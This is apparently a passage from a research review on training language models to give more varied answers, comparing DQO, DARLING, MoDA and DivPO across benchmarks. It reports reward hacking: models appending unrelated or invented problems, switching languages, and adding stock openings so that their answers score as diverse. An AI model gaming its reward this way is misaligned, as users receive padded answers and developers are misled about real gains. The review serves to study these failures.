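A model can increase its measured diversity without giving the user anything new to choose from. Chen and colleagues saw this when they used DQO with a reward only for correct final answers to mathematics problems. The model solved a problem about gold and silver coins, which earned the reward for correctness, and then went on to an unrelated exam question about powers of five. The extra text made its responses look different from one another.

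The researchers tried to stop this by giving more diversity credit to responses that resembled the prompt. The model then solved a problem about Bobby's lunch breaks and added an invented problem about Bobby's dog. The behaviour stopped when the researchers used a reward model to score the whole response instead of scoring only the final answer.

When Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of unusual four-word sequences, the model began to switch languages or comment on the difficulty of the problem when doing mathematics. The simpler reward mostly varied the wording. On general requests, its answers were judged about as good as DARLING's, but only 3.59 in ten were distinct, compared with 5.49 for DARLING.

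MoDA gives an answer a diversity reward only if its quality score passes a threshold based on five answers from the original model to the same prompt. It also penalises excessive length, the wrong language and mentions of the role number. The quality threshold proved essential, because with only a diversity reward, the model's accuracy collapsed when it used the roles. Even with the threshold and penalties, a version built on another model, GLM-4-9B, learned to open answers with phrases such as "As a model". Removing these openings raised its quality score on NoveltyBench from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the untrained model's 4.14.

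Adding quality to the reward doesn't help if diversity has too much weight. In DQO, the number added to the matrix's diagonal also controls how heavily the reward penalizes similar answers. When Chen and colleagues reduced this number from 1 to 0.1, the share of distinct word sequences on Dolly rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but the average quality score roughly halved.

Rules against duplicates have loopholes too. Puri and colleagues counted two programs as different if their code had a different structure. In one of their examples, the model wrote three programs to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits, but a programmer would see only two methods. Two programs convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, with the steps arranged slightly differently. The third counts digits by repeated division and wrongly treats 0 as having none.

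MoDA's own showcase raises a similar doubt. Asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The six roles named six different books, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The similar titles suggest that the model partly varied the words instead of searching more widely for acclaimed books.

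### Requests unlike the training data

A chat product receives far more kinds of request than any of these experiments used in training. *Forty Shades of Blue* tests most widely whether the gains carry over to other kinds of request. It trained Qwen3-8B with three of the methods and measured the average embedding distance between answers. The least familiar task is PreScience, in which the model reads earlier papers and proposes a title and abstract for a future one.

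| Training | Distance, NoveltyBench | Quality, NoveltyBench | Distance, PreScience | Quality, PreScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.224 | 4.58 | 0.155 | 4.25 |
| DARLING | 0.281 | 5.24 | 0.541 | 2.33 |
| DivPO | 0.380 | 4.87 | 0.233 | 3.96 |
| MoDA | 0.470 | 5.47 | 0.176 | 3.96 |

On NoveltyBench, all three methods improved both variety and quality. On PreScience, MoDA hardly increased variety and slightly lowered quality. DARLING's abstracts became far more varied but much worse, so many of the differences were probably useless to a scientist. On another unfamiliar task, proposing hypotheses to explain a set of data, MoDA raised the distance from 0.144 to 0.547, while quality fell from 4.03 to 3.80.

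On NoveltyBench, DivPO produced more varied answers than DARLING here but less varied ones in Li and colleagues' comparison. The two studies used different starting models and measures of diversity, so they don't establish which method is better. The later study also tested every trained model with role numbers in the prompt, although only MoDA had been trained with them.

MoDA's effect can vary with a model's settings, even when the request stays the same. When Qwen3-8B could reason before answering, MoDA raised its distance on NoveltyBench from 0.258 to 0.800, a much larger gain than without reasoning, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Developers would therefore have to recheck both variety and quality for each model and setting.

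Researchers at Meta developed DivPO and DARLING, and several of the researchers behind the annotation method work at Apple. Their papers describe experiments on research models and don't present the methods as part of a released chatbot. The models are also small by current standards. Most have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest has 70 billion. DARLING's results at 70 billion parameters are encouraging, because larger tuned models tend to repeat themselves more and so have more variety to regain.
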